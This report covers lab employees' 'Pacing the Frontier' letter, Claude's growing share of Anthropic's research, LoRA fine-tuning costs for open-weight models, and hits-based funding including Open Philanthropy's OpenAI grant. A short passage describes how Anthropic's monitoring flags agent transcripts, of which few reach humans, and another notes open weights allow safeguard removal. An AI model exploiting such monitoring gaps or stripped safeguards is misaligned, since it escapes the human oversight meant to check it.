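On 28 July 2026, employees of competing laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". That day, akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) counted 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A day later there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

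The signatories feared that AI systems would soon speed up the development of their own successors beyond anyone's control. In their letter, which appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing development. They did not ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause.

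The letter is a weak test of whether staff can influence their employers, because company leaders signed it too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, so some employees may have expected trouble even though their bosses supported it.

It also gives a hint of how much influence a small training programme can have. At least five mentors from MATS's winter 2023–24 programme signed by name, as employees of Anthropic, Google or Meta. But they may have held these views before they were involved with MATS.

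Several things followed, though it is hard to credit the letter with them. OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face attack a week earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that AI development might have to be paced to give society time to prepare. On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on the laboratories to slow down together, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published.

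About six weeks after the statement, Jacob Coxon, who had signed it, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary credits his departure with driving public concern. Amodei published his essay on pacing within days. Trump called the fears a hoax and rejected new rules, while Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said companies could pace AI safely by themselves. The White House accord that followed did not provide the international tools the signatories had requested.

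A better test is a demand that the employer would lose something by meeting. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused, so agreeing to their staff's demand could have lost them a contract. Staff have power in such a dispute because they might leave, and how much power they have depends on how hard they are to replace.

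### When AI does part of the research

AI may be making researchers easier to replace. Anthropic estimates that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large parts of the task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

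According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic calculated the figure from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders cannot easily check it. We also cannot tell from a share whether people have less to do. If total research grew by half between February and August, the part that Claude did not lead grew by about a tenth.

Estimates of the effect on productivity are even less reliable. According to gentic.news, 130 Anthropic research staff polled in March gave a median estimate that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. The title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* shows how surprising a real gain of that size would be. Redwood would prefer an outside party to run such surveys.

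By Amdahl's law, the faster agents do the routine work, the larger the share of a project's time that goes to people choosing the question and checking the results. A company that wanted more research would then look for people with good judgement and need fewer people to write code. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI says its "research intern" likewise carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

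Humans' advantage in judgement may not last. Anthropic's best model chose a better next step than the human in research sessions 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. Choosing a next step is a smaller task than deciding which problem deserves a year of work, but the models are improving at it. Checking is partly automated too. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week for further review, and only about 50 reach a person. Whoever designs the monitor has more influence over which misbehaviour is caught than whoever reads those 50.

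For now, the leverage has probably moved to people who direct and check AI's work. A small group with such people benefits because it can rent agents for routine work. A laboratory benefits more, since it can run agents on the scale of Anthropic's main internal platform, where about 30,000 were working at any one time in August. Drago's claim that capital does not reliably produce progress gets weaker as companies become able to buy more of the research directly.

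Training programmes face a further problem: researchers have usually learned judgement by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. Mentoring can replace some of that experience. In the 2024 survey, 72% of MATS alumni said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. But mentoring takes up the time of experienced researchers, who are also the people best able to direct the agents.

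## Open-weight models and what a small actor can do with them

A small group that can't outbid Meta for researchers can still download the weights (trained parameters) of an open model that a larger company spent millions of dollars training. It can then change the model's behavior without paying for the first stage of training, which has usually been the most expensive. xAI said that a later stage, reinforcement learning, took about as much computing as the first for its Grok 4 model, but a group that downloads a finished model gets the benefit of both stages.

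### Base models, assistants and agents

A base model has only learned to predict text. If you give it a question, it may continue with more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Developers train it further to make an agent or an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

Much of the competition among open models in late 2026 was over agents. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which it calls "an agentic reasoning model". In one of Amazon's demonstrations, Ergo wrote a complete chess program from a 31-word request, with no further help. Smaller base models are also available, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base.

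Someone building an augmentation tool can start from an agent model, which has abilities the builder could never afford to train. The model may also tend to finish the job without asking. A base model lacks that tendency, but the builder first has to train it to hold a conversation.

### Low-rank adaptation

The most direct way to change a model is full fine-tuning, which continues the training and lets every parameter change. This takes far more memory than running the model, because the training program stores extra numbers for each parameter it adjusts. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory.

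Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Let W be one of them, with d rows and d columns. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and γ is a fixed number that scales the correction. The product BA is the same size as W, so it can alter every entry of W, but training adjusts only the numbers in B and A. The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. At rank 1, for example, every row of BA is a multiple of the same row. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the original until training begins.

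For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the count is:

- W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, all fixed
- B and A: 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers to train

So training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. With GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three.

The B and A matrices for a whole model make up an adapter. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* puts an adapter's size at tens of megabytes, while a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. One server can hold a single copy of the model and many adapters, which suits a plan like Workshop Labs' to give each person their own model. A thousand separate models of this size would fill 16 terabytes, while one model with a thousand 50-megabyte adapters would fill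 66 gigabytes.

### How well adapters learn

In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked examples, but only with the right settings. For instance, it had to be applied to more than the attention matrices, and it needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

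In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information each score carries. In one experiment, the model attempted about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each. If each right-or-wrong score carries one bit, training supplied about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters to store them. A group that trains an assistant on simulated conversations, as Wu and colleagues did, may therefore need only a small adapter.

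Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this result because its training service, Tinker, uses LoRA. But the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also cites research in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when models learned from human feedback.

LoRA does less well when a model has to learn a large amount of new material. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a 2024 study of a Llama model in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for learning to follow instructions, but not for continued training on large amounts of text. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave the weights with very different structures, so even models with equal scores may behave differently on tasks that nobody tested.

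A small adapter is probably enough to teach a model to ask better questions, but teaching it a rare language may require a large adapter or full fine-tuning. Even then, a single graphics chip can be enough. *LLiMba* (2026) used one to adapt a model with 3 billion parameters to Sardinian, and compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 64 to 256.

### The price of an adaptation

Full fine-tuning takes about 6NT arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Running the text through the model takes 2NT, tracing the errors back through it takes 2NT, and working out how to change each parameter takes another 2NT. LoRA skips most of the last part because W stays fixed, so it takes about 4NT. That is about 67% of the computation for full fine-tuning, which matches the figure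 in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*.

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A dollar then buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations. The table applies this price to Epoch AI's estimates for three large models and to a LoRA adaptation of Ergo. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token.

| Training | Operations | Cost at this price |
|---|---|---|
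| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10^26 | $690 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10^25 | $92 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, open weights) | 5.8 × 10^24 | $8 million |
| Adapting Ergo with 50 million tokens | 1.1 × 10^19 | $15 |

Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and none of these costs includes staff, data or failed experiments. The $15 figure is also too low in practice, because a model as large as Ergo needs many chips at once, and these would spend much of their time waiting for one another. But even a hundred attempts at ten times the price would cost about $15,000, less than one of the Future of Life Foundation's stipends.

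Real projects have been almost as cheap. In January 2025, academic researchers used 1,000 worked examples to train an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters to reason at length, and named the result s1. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip per hour. The worked solutions came from Google's Gemini, so the team depended on a frontier laboratory as well as on Alibaba. DeepSeek, a much larger organization than the s1 team, reported that the extra training for DeepSeek-R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the base model.

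For a small actor, then, people cost far more than computing. Wu and colleagues paid $10 per conversation. At that rate, 5,000 conversations with real users would cost $50,000.

### The distance to the best closed models

Between January and May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the gap grows to six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

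The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat wider range for cyber tasks. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that closed models had made in April. According to The Decoder, Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

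Open models may also look better on public tests than they are, since their developers seem to tune them more heavily to those tests. This is consistent with Amazon's results for Ergo and its rivals on DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, and AI SWE, a set of private tasks from Amazon's businesses.

| Model | Maker | Weights | DeepSWE | AI SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
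| Ergo | Amazon (US) | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Open | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | Open | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | Open | 56.6 | 28.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat both closed models on the public test but was more than 20 points behind them on the private one. Amazon chose the private tasks, so they may favour Ergo, but it had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic and OpenAI over Moonshot. The table leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's V4 series, which are also among the most widely used open models.

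A lag of four months would hardly matter to many augmentation tools. If a forecasting assistant needed the best closed model in June, it could probably run on an open one by the end of the year. The lag may even disappear. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. It finds that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that is far from certain, since the average lag Epoch AI measured has grown slightly.

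### Who decides what to release

A company can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so a tool built on an open model is safe from price rises and forced upgrades. But the company can still decide not to release the weights of its next model. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, withheld those of Muse Spark in April 2026, then returned to open releases in August. Alibaba released the weights of many Qwen models but not those of Qwen3-Max. Licences also differ. Shivam reports in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* that Amazon's licence lets users modify and sell Ergo, subject to an acceptable use policy.

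Large companies give models away for commercial reasons. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* quotes an analyst who thinks open models can bring customers to a company's cloud services and chips, but doubts they will earn lasting revenue. If they don't, companies may stop releasing them, and no small actor could afford to replace them.

A few Chinese companies supply much of the open-weight market. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a news article on Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports that models from Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers make up most of the site's favourites. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of the traffic in early December and American ones for 19%. But American companies had 81% of the market for AI app downloads in the third quarter, so OpenRouter's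 users are not typical.

The US or Chinese government could interrupt this supply. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Releases from Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Thinking Machines make a small actor less dependent on China, but it still depends on large companies. Thinking Machines may be the most useful to builders of augmentation tools, because it shares their aim and has the money to train the model they would adapt.

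The same openness allows people to remove a model's safeguards.

### After the download

Adapting a large model costs much less than running it. Even the most compressed version of Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, and the full version needs 16. If each chip rented for $5 an hour, four would cost about $175,000 a year. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, so a request with 10,000 input and 1,000 output tokens costs 1.3 cents. A group with fewer than about 37,000 such requests a day would spend less by using Amazon's service than by renting the chips. But Amazon's price is for the standard model. To run an adapted one, the group needs a host that will load its adapter, and the group may have to pay for chips that sit idle at night.

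Many uses don't need a model as large as Ergo. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that fits on a phone and works without a signal, according to Mozilla. Open models can also cost less per task than closed ones of similar ability. AISI paid $6.12 per task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks that both models could solve reliably.

A good adapted model still has to reach users. Developers have published more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, and most of the public will never visit the site. Low costs strengthen premise 5, because anyone with the same idea and a few hundred dollars can probably make a similar model. The group is harder to replace if it has something others can't download, such as data from people who trust it or an agreement with a network of schools.

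The adapted model also goes out of date. An adapter adjusts the matrices of one particular model, so the group has to train another when a better open model appears. Training costs little if the group has kept its data, but it also has to test the new version with users. If better models appear every four months and testing takes two months, the group's tool will be out of date half the time.

### Serving a niche and changing the field

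Some of the clearest successes with open AI serve people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. The Sardinian model is another example. Such projects may have a large counterfactual impact, because nobody else is likely to do the work soon. But frontier laboratories don't need to change their plans in response.

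To change the field, a small group has to produce something that large developers copy. In June 2023 a hobbyist who posts as kaiokendev used LoRA to adapt a Llama model to process about 8,000 tokens at a time instead of 2,000. The method compresses the position numbers of a long text into the range the model was trained on. Researchers at Meta published the same idea within days. Later that summer, Bowen Peng, Jeffrey Quesnelle and two colleagues released a better method, YaRN, along with adapted Llama 2 models that could process up to 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek has since used YaRN in DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI in its open model gpt-oss.

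Another case is direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on choices between two answers, which Stanford researchers published in May 2023. That October, a small team at Hugging Face used it to adapt a Mistral model, and the result, Zephyr, did well for its size. Meta used the method for Llama 3 in 2024, though it might have taken the idea from Stanford's paper rather than from Zephyr.

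Small groups can therefore influence how the largest companies build models, and open weights help them do it. In the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网. But the large developers copied these methods because they were useful for almost any product. A model that can read more text helps a lawyer search her files and an agent keep track of a week's work. Meta was also so close behind kaiokendev that others would probably have found an equivalent of YaRN before long.

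An adaptation that favoured augmentation would have to show a benefit to people, and laboratories would have to want it. A group might adapt an open model to tutor students, show that the students later do better in exams taken without it, and publish the training data and the test. A frontier laboratory could copy this work within weeks. The group would probably lose its users to the laboratory's product, but it would have succeeded if its aim was to get AI companies to build better tutors.

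## Hits-based funding: whether rare large successes answer the argument

Frontier laboratories will never copy the work of most groups that adapt an open model. Hits-based funders expect most of their projects to fail and rely on a few large successes to make up for the rest.

### Karnofsky's case

Holden Karnofsky set out hits-based funding in 2016 as head of Open Philanthropy, which advises Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz on giving away their fortune. The organisation had helped them give over $4 billion by November 2025, when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

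Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He considers them equally good, because both prevent 500 deaths on average, but he gives three reasons why risky grants will often do more good on average.

First, philanthropy has had large successes before. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives. According to a history of the contraceptive pill, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on it. Second, philanthropists don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public, so they can support ideas that investors and governments avoid. Third, venture capitalists already work this way, since the returns from one enormous company can cover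 the losses on many that fail.

Karnofsky admits that he doesn't know how many failures there were for each historical success. But he argues that his examples come from a small pool, because few prominent philanthropists were interested in each issue. That makes it less likely that he picked lucky winners from thousands of candidates, but it does not give a success rate, since each of those philanthropists could have made many grants.

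Venture capital is good evidence that a few hits can pay for many failures. But investors, unlike charities, have no need to ask what would have happened without them, and this difference matters for premise 5. An investor who owns a tenth of a company worth $2 billion has shares worth $200 million even if a dozen others would have bought them, whereas a charity may have achieved almost nothing if that many other funders were ready to support the same project.

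### A portfolio of 100 grants

A philanthropist does have to ask. The expected value of a grant is:

expected value = p × V × (1 − a) − C

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of a success, a is the share of that value that would have come about without the grant, and C is the cost. The first three determine the grant's expected counterfactual impact.

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million, and two of them become hits worth $200 million each. If neither hit would have happened otherwise, the funder has spent $100 million and produced $400 million. But if 90% of each hit's value would have come about anyway, the funder has added only $40 million and lost $60 million. The portfolio breaks even if 75% of the value would have come about anyway, because the remaining quarter of $400 million is $100 million.

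Hits-based reasoning does not by itself refute replaceability, because it concerns p and V, while premise 5 concerns a. Larger hits do leave more room for error, as the table shows for a portfolio with two hits in 100 grants.

| Value of each hit | Total value of the two hits | Share that can come about anyway before the funder loses |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $100 million | 0% |
| $200 million | $400 million | 75% |
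| $1 billion | $2 billion | 95% |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | 99.5% |

A defender of hits-based funding could cite the last row to argue that even an almost entirely replaceable hit is worth paying for. That reply would be strong if a hit's size were unrelated to how replaceable it is.

### Why the largest hits may add less than they seem to

Determinism limits how much a hit can add. Suppose a tool is worth $100 million a year to its users for 20 years, or $2 billion in all. If nobody else would ever have built it, the funder adds the whole $2 billion. If others would have built it two years later, the funder adds $200 million, and if six months later, $50 million. On the weaker determinist view, people can change when a technology arrives but cannot prevent it, so the funder never adds the whole $2 billion. A $100 million portfolio with two such hits, each six months early, only breaks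 even.

The $50 million already leaves out what would have happened anyway, so a critic who discounted it again for replaceability would count the same objection twice.

The limit is looser for grants that change a technology's form. Suppose a grant gives users control of a tool that would otherwise have served advertisers, and the difference is worth $20 million a year. If that difference lasts 20 years, the grant has added $400 million, even though the technology came no earlier. A determinist would have to argue that competition soon removes the difference.

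Multiple discovery is another problem for hits-based funding. Important questions attract more researchers, so several are more likely to reach the same answer independently. If funders' projects follow the same pattern, the biggest hits are the ones others were most likely to produce anyway.

This can turn an apparent gain into a loss. Suppose the two hits are worth $350 million and $50 million, and on average half of a hit's value would have come about without the funder. A funder who applied that average to the $400 million total would expect to add $200 million. But if the share that would have come about anyway is 90% for the large hit and 10% for the small one, the funder adds $35 million and $45 million, for a total of $80 million, which is less than the portfolio cost.

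### Choosing neglected projects

Karnofsky anticipated much of this. His ideal hit is an important idea whose potential the funder sees while most of the world does not. He advises funders to hesitate over any project that would suit another funder, because they are probably either funding it slightly sooner than the other funder would have or paying for something the other funder turned down for good reasons.

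A selective funder therefore has to find projects that others neglect for bad reasons. Karnofsky thinks governments neglected the research behind the pill because it was controversial. Other good ideas are neglected because they are hard to explain or benefit people who can't pay. Such projects could have a high V and a low a, a combination that multiple discovery makes rare. Karnofsky also doesn't require strong evidence before funding an idea, since by the time that evidence exists, others have usually explored and funded it. As a result, the funder will sometimes mistake a bad idea for a neglected good one.

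It is harder to show that funders can do this. One approach is to count the money already going to a problem. About a million deaths a year are attributable to lead poisoning. Before Coefficient Giving and its partners set up a fund against it in 2024, philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on the problem, less than 1% of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria.

Low total funding shows that few people are paying now, but not how soon others would have started. Another donor had independently decided to make lead a priority and suggested the joint fund, to which twelve partners committed over $125 million. Coefficient Giving may therefore have made the effort considerably larger but started it only a little sooner.

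Better evidence would come from projects that a funder liked but could not afford. If other people achieved the intended results of 70 out of 100 such projects within five years, that would suggest the funder tends to pick work that would happen without it. If they did so for only ten, the funder would probably be good at finding neglected work, but someone would also have to check whether the other 90 were worth doing.

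### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

The most disputed bet of this kind in AI is a grant to OpenAI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded it as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015 and together pledged $1 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise more money, but capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake and kept the nonprofit in charge.

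In March 2017, between those two events, Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general funding and a board seat for Karnofsky, who would help oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

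It also explained why the grant was so much larger than its others in AI. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks. That was a good forecast of OpenAI's importance, but a funder can pick the most important organisation in a field without changing anything that organisation does.

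#### What the seat achieved

Outsiders know little about what the board seat changed, because boardroom discussions are mostly confidential. Remmelt (2023) asked in a July forum post, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, what would have happened without such funding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the OpenAI grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best. He thought the seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and had led it to emphasize alignment more, meaning the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

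Another commenter thought the grant had already proved worthwhile, because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing to alignment over four years. Will Aldred pointed out that the promise covered only 20% of the computing OpenAI had secured by 2023. He cited growth of about 4.2 times a year. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 total would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 total. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work.

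The board had less power than its formal position suggested. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. One of the three, Helen Toner, had worked for Open Philanthropy. A funder estimating the value of a board seat has to allow for the chance that staff and investors will side with the chief executive.

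#### What the money changed

The grant did not create OpenAI, which already existed. Moskovitz argued that the $30 million mattered only if OpenAI could not have raised another $30 million when its money ran out. He thought it probably could have, because he had watched investors fund Vicarious, another pure research laboratory, through many rounds based on a good story and small milestones.

The grant was 3% of the $1 billion pledge, but OpenAI later reported receiving roughly $130 million in donations. If that total includes the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of it.

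The grant could also have mattered even if the recipient would have survived without it, because research is partly luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each $1 million experiment has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. A grant that raised the budget from $100 million to $130 million would then raise the chance of at least one breakthrough from about 63% to about 73%, unless other donors would have given the same amount.

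#### Whether the effect was good

For people who worry about advanced AI, a breakthrough may itself be harmful. Nick Laing replied to Greenblatt that the grant could be strongly negative if it sped up the race between AI companies even slightly. Greenblatt answered that he would gladly accept a race 0.001% faster in exchange for an OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though he thought the true speed-up was probably much larger. Laing guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but said a decent argument could change his mind.

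Over ten years, 0.001% is about 53 minutes and 0.1% is about three and a half days. Nobody has measured the speed-up well enough to tell which is closer.

The grant may have had a larger effect by leading people to work at OpenAI. Greenblatt estimated that staff motivated by effective altruism or concern for the long-term future had sped up AI by six months to three years, though he thought their presence at OpenAI was probably good overall. He did not think most of them joined because of the grant. If the grant caused 5% of that speedup, it brought advanced AI forward by nine to 55 days.

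Karnofsky defended OpenAI on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI cared more about the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. This is a replaceability argument, and it depends on when the replacement would have appeared. In 2015 few organisations were trying to build general intelligence, so the replacement might have come years later. If so, OpenAI's existence left the world less time to prepare, even if it behaved better than the replacement would have.

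Personal ties make the judgement harder. Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that excluding friends' projects would lose some of the best opportunities. He may be right, but when a funder supports friends' projects, the people best placed to judge a grant also have reasons to think well of it.

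#### A very rich charity

By one measure, the early donors to OpenAI did very well. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The same figure appears in the title of Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which comes from a New York Times report. An evaluator who credited just 0.1% of those holdings to the 2017 grant would value it at $167 million, more than five times its cost.

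Little of that value has benefited anyone yet, though. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of its holdings. Its first $40.5 million went to more than 200 community groups such as food banks and churches. Catherine Bracy, who runs the advocacy group TechEquity, told Vox Media that the foundation would never make a decision that was bad for the company. If she is right, the donors have endowed a charity that cannot oppose the company's plans, even when its original purpose requires it to.

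### Two smaller grants

Smaller grants can be easier to judge. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of safe AI, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. A year later it added $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017*, 2017). In late 2020, MIRI announced that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

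A hits-based funder expects most grants to fail, so that result need not count against its approach. But MIRI later turned to warning the public, and in 2025 two of its leaders published a bestselling book on the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's money was for general support, so an evaluator could count the book as a late success of the grant or leave it out. General support lets a good organisation change its plans, but the funder can then claim credit for anything the organisation does well.

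The Alignment Research Center is a better candidate for a hit. Open Philanthropy supported it in 2022, around the time the team that became METR was starting there. This is one of the few grants with a documented link from a small group to a statute, in this case through METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. But some rules of this kind would probably have come anyway. Paul Christiano, the center's founder, was also well known by then, so other donors might have paid for its work.

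### When a hit does harm

Karnofsky chose his historical examples for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. One is the conservative legal movement in the United States, which donors funded for decades and which changed the legal profession. Readers will judge that change good or bad depending on their politics.

A philanthropist's project can do far more damage than it cost, mostly to other people, whereas an investor can lose no more than the money invested. If half the value of each hit would have happened anyway, the portfolio of 100 grants adds $200 million at a cost of $100 million, a net gain of $100 million. One harmful hit that does $200 million of damage, half of which would also have happened anyway, cancels that gain.

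Independent judgement makes such hits more likely. A tenth funder can rescue a good project, but it can also fund a harmful one that nine others rightly rejected. If each of ten funders has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. A funder who deliberately ignores conventional wisdom should therefore find out why others rejected a project.

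Karnofsky suggests considering a project's worst plausible outcome as well as its best, and studying the project more carefully when its worst outcome would be very bad. He added on the podcast that Open Philanthropy does not try to avoid harm at all costs, because every large project has unintended effects.

### Testing a strategy that expects to fail

At an Open Philanthropy event in 2017, Karnofsky described a funder who makes ten big bets, of which nine fail "miserably and even comically" and one goes very well. Such a strategy is hard to refute because a run of failures may be bad luck. If each bet has a 10% chance of success, all ten will fail 35% of the time. The chance of seeing only failures falls below 5% after 29 bets, or after about 150 at the 2% success rate in the example portfolio.

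Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count the successes in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 for carrying it out. A count would be useful, but somebody has to define a hit, and the definition is easy to adjust afterwards. Coefficient Giving, for example, says it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015. The field did grow enormously, but ChatGPT would have drawn many people into it anyway.

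A business that keeps losing money eventually closes. Coefficient Giving itself notes that philanthropy has no such mechanism, so a funder with a loyal donor can be wrong for decades. The remedy is for the funder to write down what would count as failure before making a grant. For a grant to a deliberation tool for town councils, it could record the following.

| Before the grant | Example | Evidence against the grant |
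|---|---|---|
| The chance of success, with a date | 5% that 200 councils use the tool by 2030 | No successes in 100 grants with the same estimate, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time |
| Who else is working on it, and the expected lag | Two other teams, at least three years behind | An independent team releases an equally good tool within six months |
| Why other funders declined | Three found it too hard to explain to their donors | One of them had found a serious flaw |
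| What the grantee will do differently | Test whether members understand each proposal better | The group measures only how many members log in |
| The harm that would end support | A company uses the tool's records to train agents that replace the councils' staff | The group learns of this and keeps supplying the records |

Open Philanthropy did part of this for OpenAI. It planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how well the two organizations agreed about risk. But it published no thresholds, so nearly any answer could have counted as good enough. It could have named one or two decisions it expected the board seat to change by 2020, and asked someone with no ties to OpenAI to check.
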